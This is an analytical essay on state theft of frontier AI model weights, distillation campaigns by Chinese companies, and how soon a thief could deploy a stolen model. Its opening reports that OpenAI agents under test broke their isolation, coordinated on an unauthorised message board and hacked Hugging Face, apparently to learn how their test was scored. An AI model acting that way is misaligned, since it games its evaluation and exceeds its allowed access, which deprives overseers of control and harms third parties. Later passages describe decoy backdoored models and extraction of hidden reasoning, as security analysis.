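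Three months later AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an automated system ran the whole intrusion. Over a weekend it gained access to several internal groups of machines and to some internal datasets and credentials. The company recorded more than 17,000 events. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models on its site, and at the time it did not know whose agents had broken in.

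The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored. No state was involved, and the agents were not trying to steal a closed model's weights.

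Few governments can mount a 100-person operation, partly because good hackers are hard to find. The break-in suggests that AI tools could ease that shortage. Hugging Face judged that such tools lower the cost of "a broad, patient, multi-stage campaign". A state with a capable model and enough compute could perhaps do with a small team what once needed dozens of specialists. More states could then attempt a theft, and the leading ones could attempt more of them. How many more is a guess, because one accidental attack on one company is very little evidence.

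Defenders have the same tools. Hugging Face's own AI system helped to spot the intrusion, and AI agents reconstructed the attack from the records in hours, when it would normally have taken the company days. The commercial models the company first tried refused to analyse real attack data, so it had to run GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. A large AI developer would have its own models, so it would probably cope better than most victims.

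AI is likely to help a thief most with breaking in and finding the weights, since much of that work is reading, writing code and trying things many times. It does not speed up the network's outbound connection. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were conspicuous, and the company noticed them within days. A thief who had to send two terabytes through a narrow connection over six months would need agents that could avoid detection for that long, and this attack gives no evidence that they can.

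## Has a state already stolen a frontier model?

As of 5 December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of any model's weights up to December 2025. Criminals have since stolen at least one private model, from a healthcare organisation, but no confirmed theft from a frontier developer appears to have come to light.

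The leading developers seem to be exposed. On 4 December the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3 on RAND's five-point scale. A company at level 3 should be able to stop criminal gangs and insiders, but not the standard operations of a leading state. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify its report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Anthropic said countering advanced state-backed threats needed more investment, while OpenAI said it protected its models with several layers of defence, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). If the assessments are right, a leading state could probably have stolen a model from either company, but they don't show that one did.

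### The public record

| When | Victim | What outsiders got | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Meta | Weights of LLaMA | Someone unknown, who posted them online |
| 2023 | OpenAI | Details from staff discussions | A private individual, OpenAI believed |
| 2023 | Microsoft | Customers' email, including US officials' | A China-linked group, according to Microsoft; China denied it |
| 2023–24 | Microsoft | Executives' email and some source code | Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to the US and British governments |
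| 2024 | Mistral | Weights of an older model | An employee of a customer |
| 2023–25 | North American research institutions | Research data | A China-linked group, according to Google |
| 2026 | Anthropic | Use of Claude Mythos | People using a contractor's credentials |
| 2026 | A healthcare organisation | A private AI model and drug research | An extortion gang |
| 2026 | A company that makes AI media tools | Source code, prompts and model scripts | An extortion gang |

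Outsiders got model files from Meta, Mistral and the healthcare organisation, but there is no sign that a state was involved in any of those cases. The intruders with suspected links to states took email, source code and research data.

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not recall those people already had. Any intelligence service could have downloaded LLaMA, but it would not have gained a frontier model. OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4 that March, and Meta published LLaMA's successor openly in July.

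A smaller leak involved the French company Mistral. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that it answered much like a model Mistral sold only through its interface. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic" employee of an early customer had leaked a less precise copy of an old model. He seemed relaxed about it and suggested that the poster credit the company.

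Both companies lost control of the files after giving them to outsiders. That is a reason to worry about every partner that holds a copy of a frontier model, however well the developer guards its own servers.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details from a forum where employees discussed their latest technology, but did not reach the systems where the company built and kept its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, later warned the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and others from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disagreed with his account of its security.

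Although the hacker stole no model, that breach may still have harmed OpenAI, because staff share insights in their discussions. OpenAI has not published what the hacker read, so outsiders cannot judge how valuable it was.

Bengio and colleagues give an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems as their example of other breaches at leading AI companies. Microsoft has suffered two large email breaches. In May 2023 hackers used a stolen digital key to read the email of more than 20 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. Microsoft linked them to China, whose foreign ministry dismissed the accusation as disinformation. That November a different group, which Microsoft linked to Russia, guessed the password of an old test account and read the messages of Microsoft's senior executives and security staff. It later used what it learned to reach some of the company's source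 code. Russia has denied earlier American accusations of hacking.

Microsoft has not reported the loss of any AI model in either intrusion. But it was already running OpenAI's models for its customers, so intruders who got deep enough into Microsoft's systems might have found weights there.

In the 2026 case at Anthropic, Bloomberg reported that people had gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos, a model the company had held back because of its hacking ability. They reportedly used a contractor's credentials and details exposed in a breach at Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI developers. They could query the model as an approved customer could, which is far short of copying its weights. But for a state that wanted help with a particular hacking operation, a few weeks of undetected use might be nearly as good as a copy, without needing chips to run the model.

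### What Google found in 2026

Google is better placed than most to notice attacks on AI companies, since it develops frontier models and owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for others. In February 2026 Google wrote that it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by "advanced persistent threat" groups, which are skilled, patient hackers who usually work for states. It had, however, seen private companies and researchers frequently try to copy models by querying them.

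Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, covers the second quarter of the year. In that period, state-sponsored spies and extortion gangs increasingly pursued private AI research and models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026). The targets included hospitals, government bodies and military organisations that use AI, as well as the companies that develop it.

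Extortion gangs carried out the completed thefts of models and code that Google described. In one, attackers stole drug research and a private AI model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish both unless it paid. In another, they took source code, prompts, model scripts and credentials from a company that works on AI-generated media (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). The victims were in North America and Europe, and Google did not name them. A healthcare organisation's model is probably small and specialised, so these cases show that gangs now value such files but provide little evidence of how hard it would be to take terabytes from a frontier developer.

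The main state-linked case is that of UNC6508, a group that Google links to China. It spent more than a year secretly stealing data from American and Canadian academic, medical and military research institutions. The group was active from September 2023 to November 2025 and sought information on AI, defence intelligence, unmanned vehicles and medical research, among other subjects, according to iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities*. Public accounts do not establish how much of the stolen data concerned AI, and they do not describe any of the institutions as a frontier developer. The Chinese government regularly denies hacking accusations.

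SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that Google also suspects UNC6508 of running open-weight models in other organisations' cloud accounts, where the companies that sell access to closed models could not monitor its prompts. If so, the group already had a free model that was good enough for some of its work. An intelligence service in that position has less reason to take on the effort and risk of stealing a closed model, at least until closed models can do something it badly wants and open ones can't.

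### Thefts in other directions

Most public accusations of AI espionage are American accusations against China, partly because the leading closed models are American and partly because American companies and prosecutors publish more. Other states steal technology too, including the United States. In 2014 Der Spiegel and The New York Times reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. According to the documents, the agency had broken into the servers of the Chinese company Huawei and obtained the source code of some of its products. It wanted to find out whether Huawei worked for the Chinese military and to spy through Huawei equipment in other countries. The agency said it did not steal trade secrets to help American companies. Because the evidence came from the agency's own files, this is one of the best-supported cases of a state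 taking a foreign technology company's code.

China makes accusations too, usually with less evidence that outsiders can check. In December 2024 its national cyber emergency centre accused a US intelligence agency of stealing trade secrets from a research institute for advanced materials and from a technology company working on energy and digital systems. The centre named neither victim and did not allege the theft of an AI model.

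Chinese AI companies can be careless as well. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it, and nobody has shown whether an intelligence service had found it first. Stealing the weights of many Chinese models would be pointless because Moonshot, DeepSeek and others publish them. A foreign service would want their unreleased models, training code or methods.

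The chip industry has a longer record of suspected state theft. According to the Dutch newspaper NRC, a group called Chimera, which researchers link to China, was inside the network of the Dutch chipmaker NXP from late 2017 to early 2020 and took chip designs. NXP said the theft caused it no material damage. The Taiwanese security company CyCraft traced break-ins at seven or more of the island's chip companies to the same group. In March 2024 South Korea's intelligence service accused North Korean hackers of taking design drawings from two makers of chip equipment. China and North Korea routinely deny such charges.

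### Could a theft have stayed secret?

A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the owner has to notice the copying itself. Companies often take a long time to do so. Chimera spent more than two years inside NXP, and UNC6508 spent more than one year inside research institutions. When hackers broke into email hosted by Microsoft in 2023, the US State Department noticed before Microsoft did. A US government review board found in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had got the key they used.

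Stealing a frontier model's weights would be somewhat harder to hide than these thefts were, because the weights are much larger than emails or chip designs.

A company that discovered a theft would have strong reasons to keep quiet. The news would alarm customers and investors, and other thieves would learn that the defences could be beaten. Investigators might also want to watch the intruder before cutting off access. OpenAI kept quiet about even a fairly modest breach in 2023.

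On the other hand, developers are willing to accuse foreign rivals publicly. Anthropic has accused Alibaba and other Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). But I doubt it would be as ready to publicise a theft of its weights, because that would make it look careless, rather than wronged by its customers.

 

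Secrets known to many people also tend to come out. Newspapers reported the OpenAI breach about a year and a half after it happened. The theft of a frontier model would cause far more argument inside a company, so a theft that the company knew about in 2023 or 2024 would probably be public by now. One that it never noticed, or discovered only recently, might not be.

A government may know more about a theft than the company does. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI developers lack access to governments' classified intelligence on threats. An intelligence service could learn of a theft by spying on the thief, then say nothing in order to protect its source. For example, the United States kept Venona, the effort that exposed Klaus Fuchs, secret until 1995.

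A state that had stolen a model would have the strongest reasons of anyone to hide it. If the owner learned of the theft, it would find and close the way in, and the thief would lose its chance at the next model. Since models go out of date within a year or so, continued access could be worth more than any single copy. Exposure might also bring sanctions or a retaliatory theft.

How reassuring the silence is depends on how many thefts would have become public by now. Suppose someone starts with a 20 per cent chance that a state has stolen a frontier model. The silence lowers that chance to about 11 per cent if half of such thefts would have become public, but only to about 18 per cent if one in ten would have. The starting figure is invented, but the calculation shows why people who agree about the public record can reasonably disagree about whether a theft has happened.

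### Would a stolen model show in products?

The best argument that no such theft has happened is that a stolen model is valuable only if someone uses it, and using it leaves traces. A company that was months behind and suddenly matched the leader would attract attention. So would a model with the same habits and mistakes as a rival's. Users of Miqu recognised its origin within days, without any help from Mistral.

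The public record fits this argument fairly well. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, many of which come from China. If Chinese companies had been selling copies of the leading American models, that gap should have closed, at least for a while. Companies elsewhere would also have struggled to hide this from their own engineers, who change jobs and talk.

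A state could use a stolen model without putting it on sale. It could give a copy to a few hundred intelligence analysts or hackers, whose work the public never sees. It could also use the model to help its researchers, and any gain would look like ordinary progress. A copy also might not match the owner's product, because the weights alone are enough to use the full model cheaply in some cases but not all, according to *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024).

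Similarity between two models has also become weaker evidence that one was stolen. Companies train models on the outputs of other companies' models, so a model that answers like Claude may have learned from Claude's answers without anyone stealing Claude's weights. A thief could falsely claim to have trained on outputs, or retrain a stolen model until it answered differently.

The argument from products therefore counts heavily against the possibility that a company has been openly selling a stolen frontier model, but much less against small, secret use by a government. Given the reported state of the developers' defences and the number of operations that leading states can run, it would not be very surprising if one of these states held a copy of some frontier model from the past few years. This still seems somewhat less likely than not, because open-weight models have met some of the same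 needs, the files are large, and no hint of a theft has leaked.

Stolen insights would be even harder to detect from outside than a stolen model. TSMC could examine Samsung's chips and still could not prove what Liang Mong-song had passed on, and a rival's training method leaves even less to examine. Intruders have already read one leading developer's internal discussions. A state is more likely to have acquired some of the leading developers' techniques than any of their models.

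## Is copying a model by questioning it a form of theft?

No frontier developer has said publicly that a foreign state took its weights, but several American developers have said that Chinese companies copied their models' capabilities. They say the companies used distillation, which does not involve taking the weights.

### Learning from another model's answers

A developer begins with a large set of questions in an area where its own model is weak, such as physics or programming. It puts them to a stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the replies. It then discards the bad replies and trains its own model, the student, to predict the rest token by token, as with any other training text. Since the replies show how the teacher works through a problem, the student picks up some of the teacher's habits along with its answers.

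In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and could reuse the examples without querying OpenAI's models again. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. The case comes from The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

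"Distillation" used to have a stricter meaning. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token it might choose, and in 2015 researchers described a way to train a second model to match all of those probabilities. Customers of a commercial model don't see them. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects in February 2026 by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, therefore describes today's practice as training on synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote.

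A teacher can also remove errors from data the developer already has, or grade a student's attempts at hard problems so that training rewards the good ones, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. The most useful thing a teacher can supply is probably its step-by-step reasoning. Many American companies hide this reasoning from customers and accuse rivals of wording questions to bring it out. Lambert thinks it would be very hard to train on the answers without the reasoning.

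### What a student does not learn

Distillation improves a model that the developer already has. The developer still needs the chips, data and engineers to build that model, and the teacher model's answers cover only the questions it was asked.

In the reinforcement learning part of training, a model attempts problems repeatedly and learns from its own successes. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing, and a stronger model's attempts can't replace them. Lambert argued in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that distillation therefore contributes less to finished models than it once did. It can give a model a quick start in a field where it is weak, but much more work has to follow.

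Distillation sometimes fails. Lambert reports that answers from some teachers have unexpectedly made students worse, and that the best teacher for a given student is often a smaller model rather than the strongest one. His team has built open models partly from other models' outputs, so he knows the practical difficulties, though he also has an interest in keeping the practice acceptable. He thinks a student can surpass its teacher, and says Anthropic's Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Opus model from which it had partly learned.

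Outsiders can hardly measure how much a particular company has gained from distillation. The direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the distilled answers and once without. CNAS points out that analysts lack the company's starting model, its data and the answers it collected, and that the two runs could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and coding tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce this pattern, but so would a company putting its limited chips into the skills customers pay for.

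CNAS nevertheless infers that the gains are large, because capable companies in a competitive market would hardly go to so much trouble for nothing. But this shows only that the companies find distillation worth its low price.

People closer to the work disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The blogger Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, doubts that Chinese companies would suffer much if it stopped. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent companies that lack the data ByteDance or Xiaomi has. The sceptics' view seems more likely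 to be right, at least for companies that already train strong models, because they explain the mechanism in more detail than the official did.

### Anthropic's report

The accusation became prominent in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a cheap reasoning model called R1. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 OpenAI repeated the accusation in a letter to Congress, and Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models but did not say who was behind it.

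Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, gave far more detail. It alleged that three Chinese companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The token figures below are rough, because they multiply each company's number of exchanges by Lambert's guess of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

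| Company | Alleged exchanges | Rough number of tokens | What the questions targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Coding, data analysis, using tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Coding by AI agents, using tools |

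CNAS compares the total with the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens, and concludes that even a third of the total would be orders of magnitude larger. But the three companies took unequal shares. MiniMax's would be 20 to 50 times the size of R1's dataset, while DeepSeek's would be smaller than that dataset. Lambert thought DeepSeek's share would have a negligible effect on its next model, but that the other two companies had collected enough to improve theirs meaningfully. These figures leave out any campaign that Anthropic missed and anything the companies collected from other providers.

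Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. The companies allegedly reached it through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic said it had identified the companies "with high confidence" from internet addresses and request metadata. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and some led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic was well placed to know, but it also competes with the companies it accused and used the report to argue for stricter limits on chip exports to China. It did not object to distillation itself, which it said AI companies routinely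 use to make cheaper versions of their own models.

### The US government's accusations

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memorandum to federal agencies, known as NSTM-4, that "foreign entities, principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) called them "China-backed actors", which goes beyond the memorandum's description of where the entities are based. Kratsios also conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times.

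China's embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander" (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said they were groundless and smeared the achievements of China's AI industry (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*).

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cyber defence agency CISA issued a joint advisory. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the advisory's central claim, that these campaigns are "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies judged that the Chinese government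 likely knew. By CyberScoop's account, they said Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but does not direct it.

The advisory disputes DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 because it leaves out the true cost of data gained by distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. But DeepSeek had never presented the figure as the whole cost, so the objection applies better to people who read it that way.

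The advisory also alleges that Moonshot used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on that model. The agencies may have seen request records that he hasn't, but those records would not show how much the data improved Kimi K3.

### China's replies

China's commerce ministry answered the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory on Chinese AI* (2026), saying the allegations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis". It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and that it helps poorer countries share in the benefits of AI. The ministry accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect a few companies' monopoly, and said that some American companies impose unfair terms on users,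 such as broad geographic restrictions. It offered to discuss the issue with the US government, but promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext for acting against Chinese companies.

Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* noted that her statement did not address the allegations against each company, and that none of the six companies was publicly known to have rebutted them.

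China's commerce ministry had argued in July, in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, that Chinese models are not copies because they come out very close to the release dates of American ones and already lead in some skills. The dates do little to rebut the charge, since a company can distil a rival's previous model while the rival finishes the next. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology observed, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also calling the practice widespread in both countries.

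The ministry is right that American companies distil Chinese models. Thinking Machines, for example, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But Moonshot publishes its weights for others to use, so Thinking Machines did not need false accounts. The ministry comes closest to answering the charge of fraud when it complains about geographic restrictions, which implies that Chinese companies were evading rules that should not exist.

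Chinese officials were a little more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against it when it amounted to intellectual property theft, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. They made no firm commitment. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins.

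### Theft, breach of contract or espionage?

The clearest wrong in copying a model this way is a breach of contract. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing systems. Developers broke such terms long before 2026, and Lambert recalls that academics and open-model builders in the United States worried about such breaches in 2022 and 2023. He knows of no action against the smaller developers.

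It is unsettled whether distillation is also a crime. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* favours sanctions, but accepts that courts have yet to decide whether a model's answers can be trade secrets. A charge of unauthorised access to a computer might fit better, because the accounts were fraudulent. In Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), a Chinese compliance specialist said American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Another reason may be that a judgment would be hard to enforce in China.

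Much of the American industry dislikes calling distillation theft. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, in which they called the technique essential and asked policymakers to deal with unlawful extraction through narrower rules. These companies sell chips and computers or build on open models, so they would lose from a broad crackdown. Beren objects on different grounds, that Western companies also draw on outside skill when they pay people to produce training data. Those people, however, agree to provide it, unlike a company whose model is copied without permission.

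Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy, since they trained their own models on other people's writing and now face lawsuits over it. The Next Web accepts that evading access controls differs from collecting text on the open web, but says the difference is smaller than the advisory suggests.

By contrast, CNAS presents distillation as one way the Chinese Communist Party works around its shortage of chips. It suggests that the campaigns may have been coordinated, because three companies used similar methods. A simpler explanation is that they bought access from the same kind of reseller. Reuters found that in its documents the Chinese government encourages distillation, mainly to make AI cheap enough for factories, but does not tell companies to distil American models.

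The evidence that the Chinese state benefits is stronger. A Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked on a system that uses a DeepSeek model, according to CNAS. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that distilled models are used, or proposed, for surveillance and military and cyber operations. But the state can benefit from a company's misconduct without ordering it, as the judge found in Linwei Ding's case.

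"Theft" fits better when a company lies about who it is, or tricks a model into revealing hidden reasoning, because the company is taking something the owner tried to withhold. The word fits less well when a company pays for ordinary answers and learns from them, though doing so breaks a promise. Either is espionage only if done by or for a government, and no public evidence shows that in these cases. An intelligence service could use the same method through a front company, and the developer probably couldn't tell it from any other suspicious customer.

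### Compared with stealing the weights

The answers are cheap to buy. At RAND's 2024 estimate of inference costs, the 150 to 400 billion tokens that Anthropic's report implies would cost roughly $1 million to $2 million. Customers pay more than the cost of inference, but even at five times that cost the bill would be no more than $10 million, RAND's budget limit for a standard state operation.

| | Questioning the model | Stealing the weights |
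|---|---|---|
| Cost | Perhaps $1 million to $10 million for the answers, plus a model of one's own to train on them | Up to $10 million for a standard state operation, possibly more, plus chips to run the model |
| Risk | Closed accounts, doctored answers, perhaps sanctions | Exposure, prosecution of anyone caught, perhaps retaliation |
| Completeness | Part of the skills that the questions cover | The whole model |
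| Speed | Weeks or months of collecting and training, once the owner offers access | Probably months to get in, then use within days, perhaps before the owner releases the model |

Distillation is therefore cheaper only for someone who already has a good model. It is also much safer. When developers close accounts, resellers open new ones, and none of the accused companies is known to have had a researcher imprisoned. The main technical danger is bad data. The September advisory suggests that providers quietly switch suspected distillers to weaker models and alter the answers of confirmed ones. A company that didn't notice would train its model on deliberately poor data.

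If a state's companies already train strong models, distillation probably reduces its need to steal weights. Those companies can give their models some of a rival model's skills at their own expense, without the government having to risk an intelligence operation. States without such companies also benefit when the resulting models are open-weight.

Distillation is an incomplete substitute for stealing a model's weights, partly because stolen weights would make distillation work better. A thief with the weights could see the probabilities and reasoning that the owner hides, and could query the model as much as its chips allowed without opening an account. A company practised at distillation would therefore gain more from a stolen model than one that could only run it.

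Distillation is also useless against a model that its owner does not offer to anyone. When a company withholds its best system from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, outsiders can question it only by obtaining an approved user's access. The more tightly the company restricts access, the more a rival state has to gain from stealing the weights.

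## Could a state deploy a stolen model before its owner?

A state that stole an unreleased model might deploy it widely before its owner did, but only if stealing, installing and adapting it took less time than the owner's delay between training and release.

Even then, the thief would rarely be the first to use the model. American developers often use their most capable models internally for months before selling them, according to a December 2026 analysis in the ChinaTalk newsletter, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* The thief would therefore be using the model before the owner's customers but after its staff. The main exception is work the owner would refuse to do, such as attacking another country's networks.

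### An example in months

Suppose a developer finishes a model with two terabytes of weights on 1 January, and a thief already inside its network can send out 3 megabits a second unnoticed. Copying the files takes about two months. The thief then needs perhaps two weeks to get the model running and a month to test and adapt it, so it could deploy the model around mid-April. That is six weeks after the owner if the owner releases the model at the start of March, but six weeks before if the owner waits until June.

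The table also includes two other thieves. One compresses the files 16-fold before sending them, which may reduce the model's quality. The other is still outside the network when training ends and needs six months to reach the weights. All the periods except the copying times are guesses.

| Thief | Months needed | Owner releases after 2 months | Owner releases after 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already inside, copies the full files | 3.5 | Owner first by 1.5 | Thief first by 1.5 |
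| Already inside, shrinks the files | 1.6 | Thief first by 0.4 | Thief first by 3.4 |
| Starts from outside | 9.5 | Owner first by 7.5 | Owner first by 4.5 |

Whether a state could deploy a stolen model first depends most on when it broke in. A state that started only after hearing of an impressive new model would probably be too late. One that broke in a year earlier, ready to take whatever the developer built next, could deploy first even if the owner waited only a fairly short time before release. This is realistic because state intruders often stay in a network for years.

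A thief could steal the weights before training ended, since developers save copies along the way. But an early copy would lack much of the finished model's ability. Developers first train a model to predict text and only then use reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the two stages in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text almost equally well, but o3 scored 149 on a general index of ability and GPT-4o only 127, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A thief with a copy from before the second stage would have to do the reinforcement learning itself or steal the finished version later.

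### Why owners wait

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview shows how caution lengthens the delay before release. In April 2026 the company limited the model to selected organisations. On 9 June it began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards on some requests, to the public. The public waited about two months, plus the time Anthropic had spent on testing before April. A thief already inside the company might have had a working copy by then, without the safeguards, while the selected organisations were still repairing their software. There is no evidence that anyone did this.

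Mythos Preview would have been an unusually good model to steal. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues from a combined index of test scores that the model represented more than eight months of ordinary progress in two months.

Government review before release adds to the delay. Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* reports that when Moonshot announced the model in July 2026, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick said such open-weight models might make the US government question whether to slow Anthropic and OpenAI by reviewing their models first. Competition therefore creates pressure for shorter reviews, but according to ChinaTalk, US regulation is heading towards longer waits, with companies continuing to build new models but holding them back for testing.

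ChinaTalk considers what would happen if American companies waited an extra six months to release their models. Chinese companies learn a great deal from models already on sale, partly through distillation, so they would also lose about six months of new material. ChinaTalk concludes that the true gap between the two countries would probably hold and might widen.

That argument works for a rival that learns from public models, but a thief can take a model that isn't for sale. In the example above, adding six months to a two-month delay would put the thief who copies the full files four and a half months ahead of the owner, and the thief who started from outside only six weeks behind. Longer testing may still be worth it because it can reveal dangers that would otherwise be missed, but it also gives a thief more time.

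Kaplan has proposed, among other measures, that developers wait for a period before using a frontier model internally to build its successor. During that wait, a thief could be the first to use the model for AI research as well as the first to deploy it widely.

### Running someone else's model

A thief needs inference chips to use a stolen model. A few dozen are enough for a trial, but giving the model to thousands of officials would take far more.

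Developers optimize the code that runs a model for particular chips. If the owner uses chips that Google or Amazon designed, that code will be of little help to a thief with chips from Nvidia or the Chinese company Huawei. The thief's engineers would have to work out how the weights fit together and write their own version. Chinese companies already do similar work whenever another developer publishes a large model, so they could probably do it in weeks. A state without such engineers might take much longer, or fail to get the model running at a useful speed.

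The state also has to decide how far to trust a model it didn't build. The owner might have marked the model, for instance by training it to give an odd reply to a secret question. Anyone who could ask a suspicious product that question would then recognise the copy. This might discourage a state from selling a stolen model, but it would do little to stop secret use, because the owner would have no chance to ask the question.

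A thief would worry more about a hidden alteration. An owner that expected a theft could leave a decoy model on its servers, trained to write subtly faulty code in certain circumstances. It couldn't easily do this to the real model without exposing its own staff to the faults. A thief using the model for hacking could check most of the results, since a break-in either works or fails. If the thief used the model to write code for its own AI research, faults would be harder to spot and might spread into the next model the thief trained.

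### A tenth of the chips, a tenth of the copies

Each running copy of a model needs the same computing power whoever owns it. A thief with a tenth as many chips as the owner, of equal quality, can therefore run about a tenth as many copies, or about 20,000 if the owner can run 200,000.

The ratio may be worse for China. ChinaTalk relies on an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. At that ratio, China could run 12,500 copies of the stolen model.

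If each copy did the work of one person, 12,500 copies could staff 125 of the 100-person operations that RAND treats as standard for a leading state. That would be plenty for espionage, and many military and intelligence tasks need far fewer copies.

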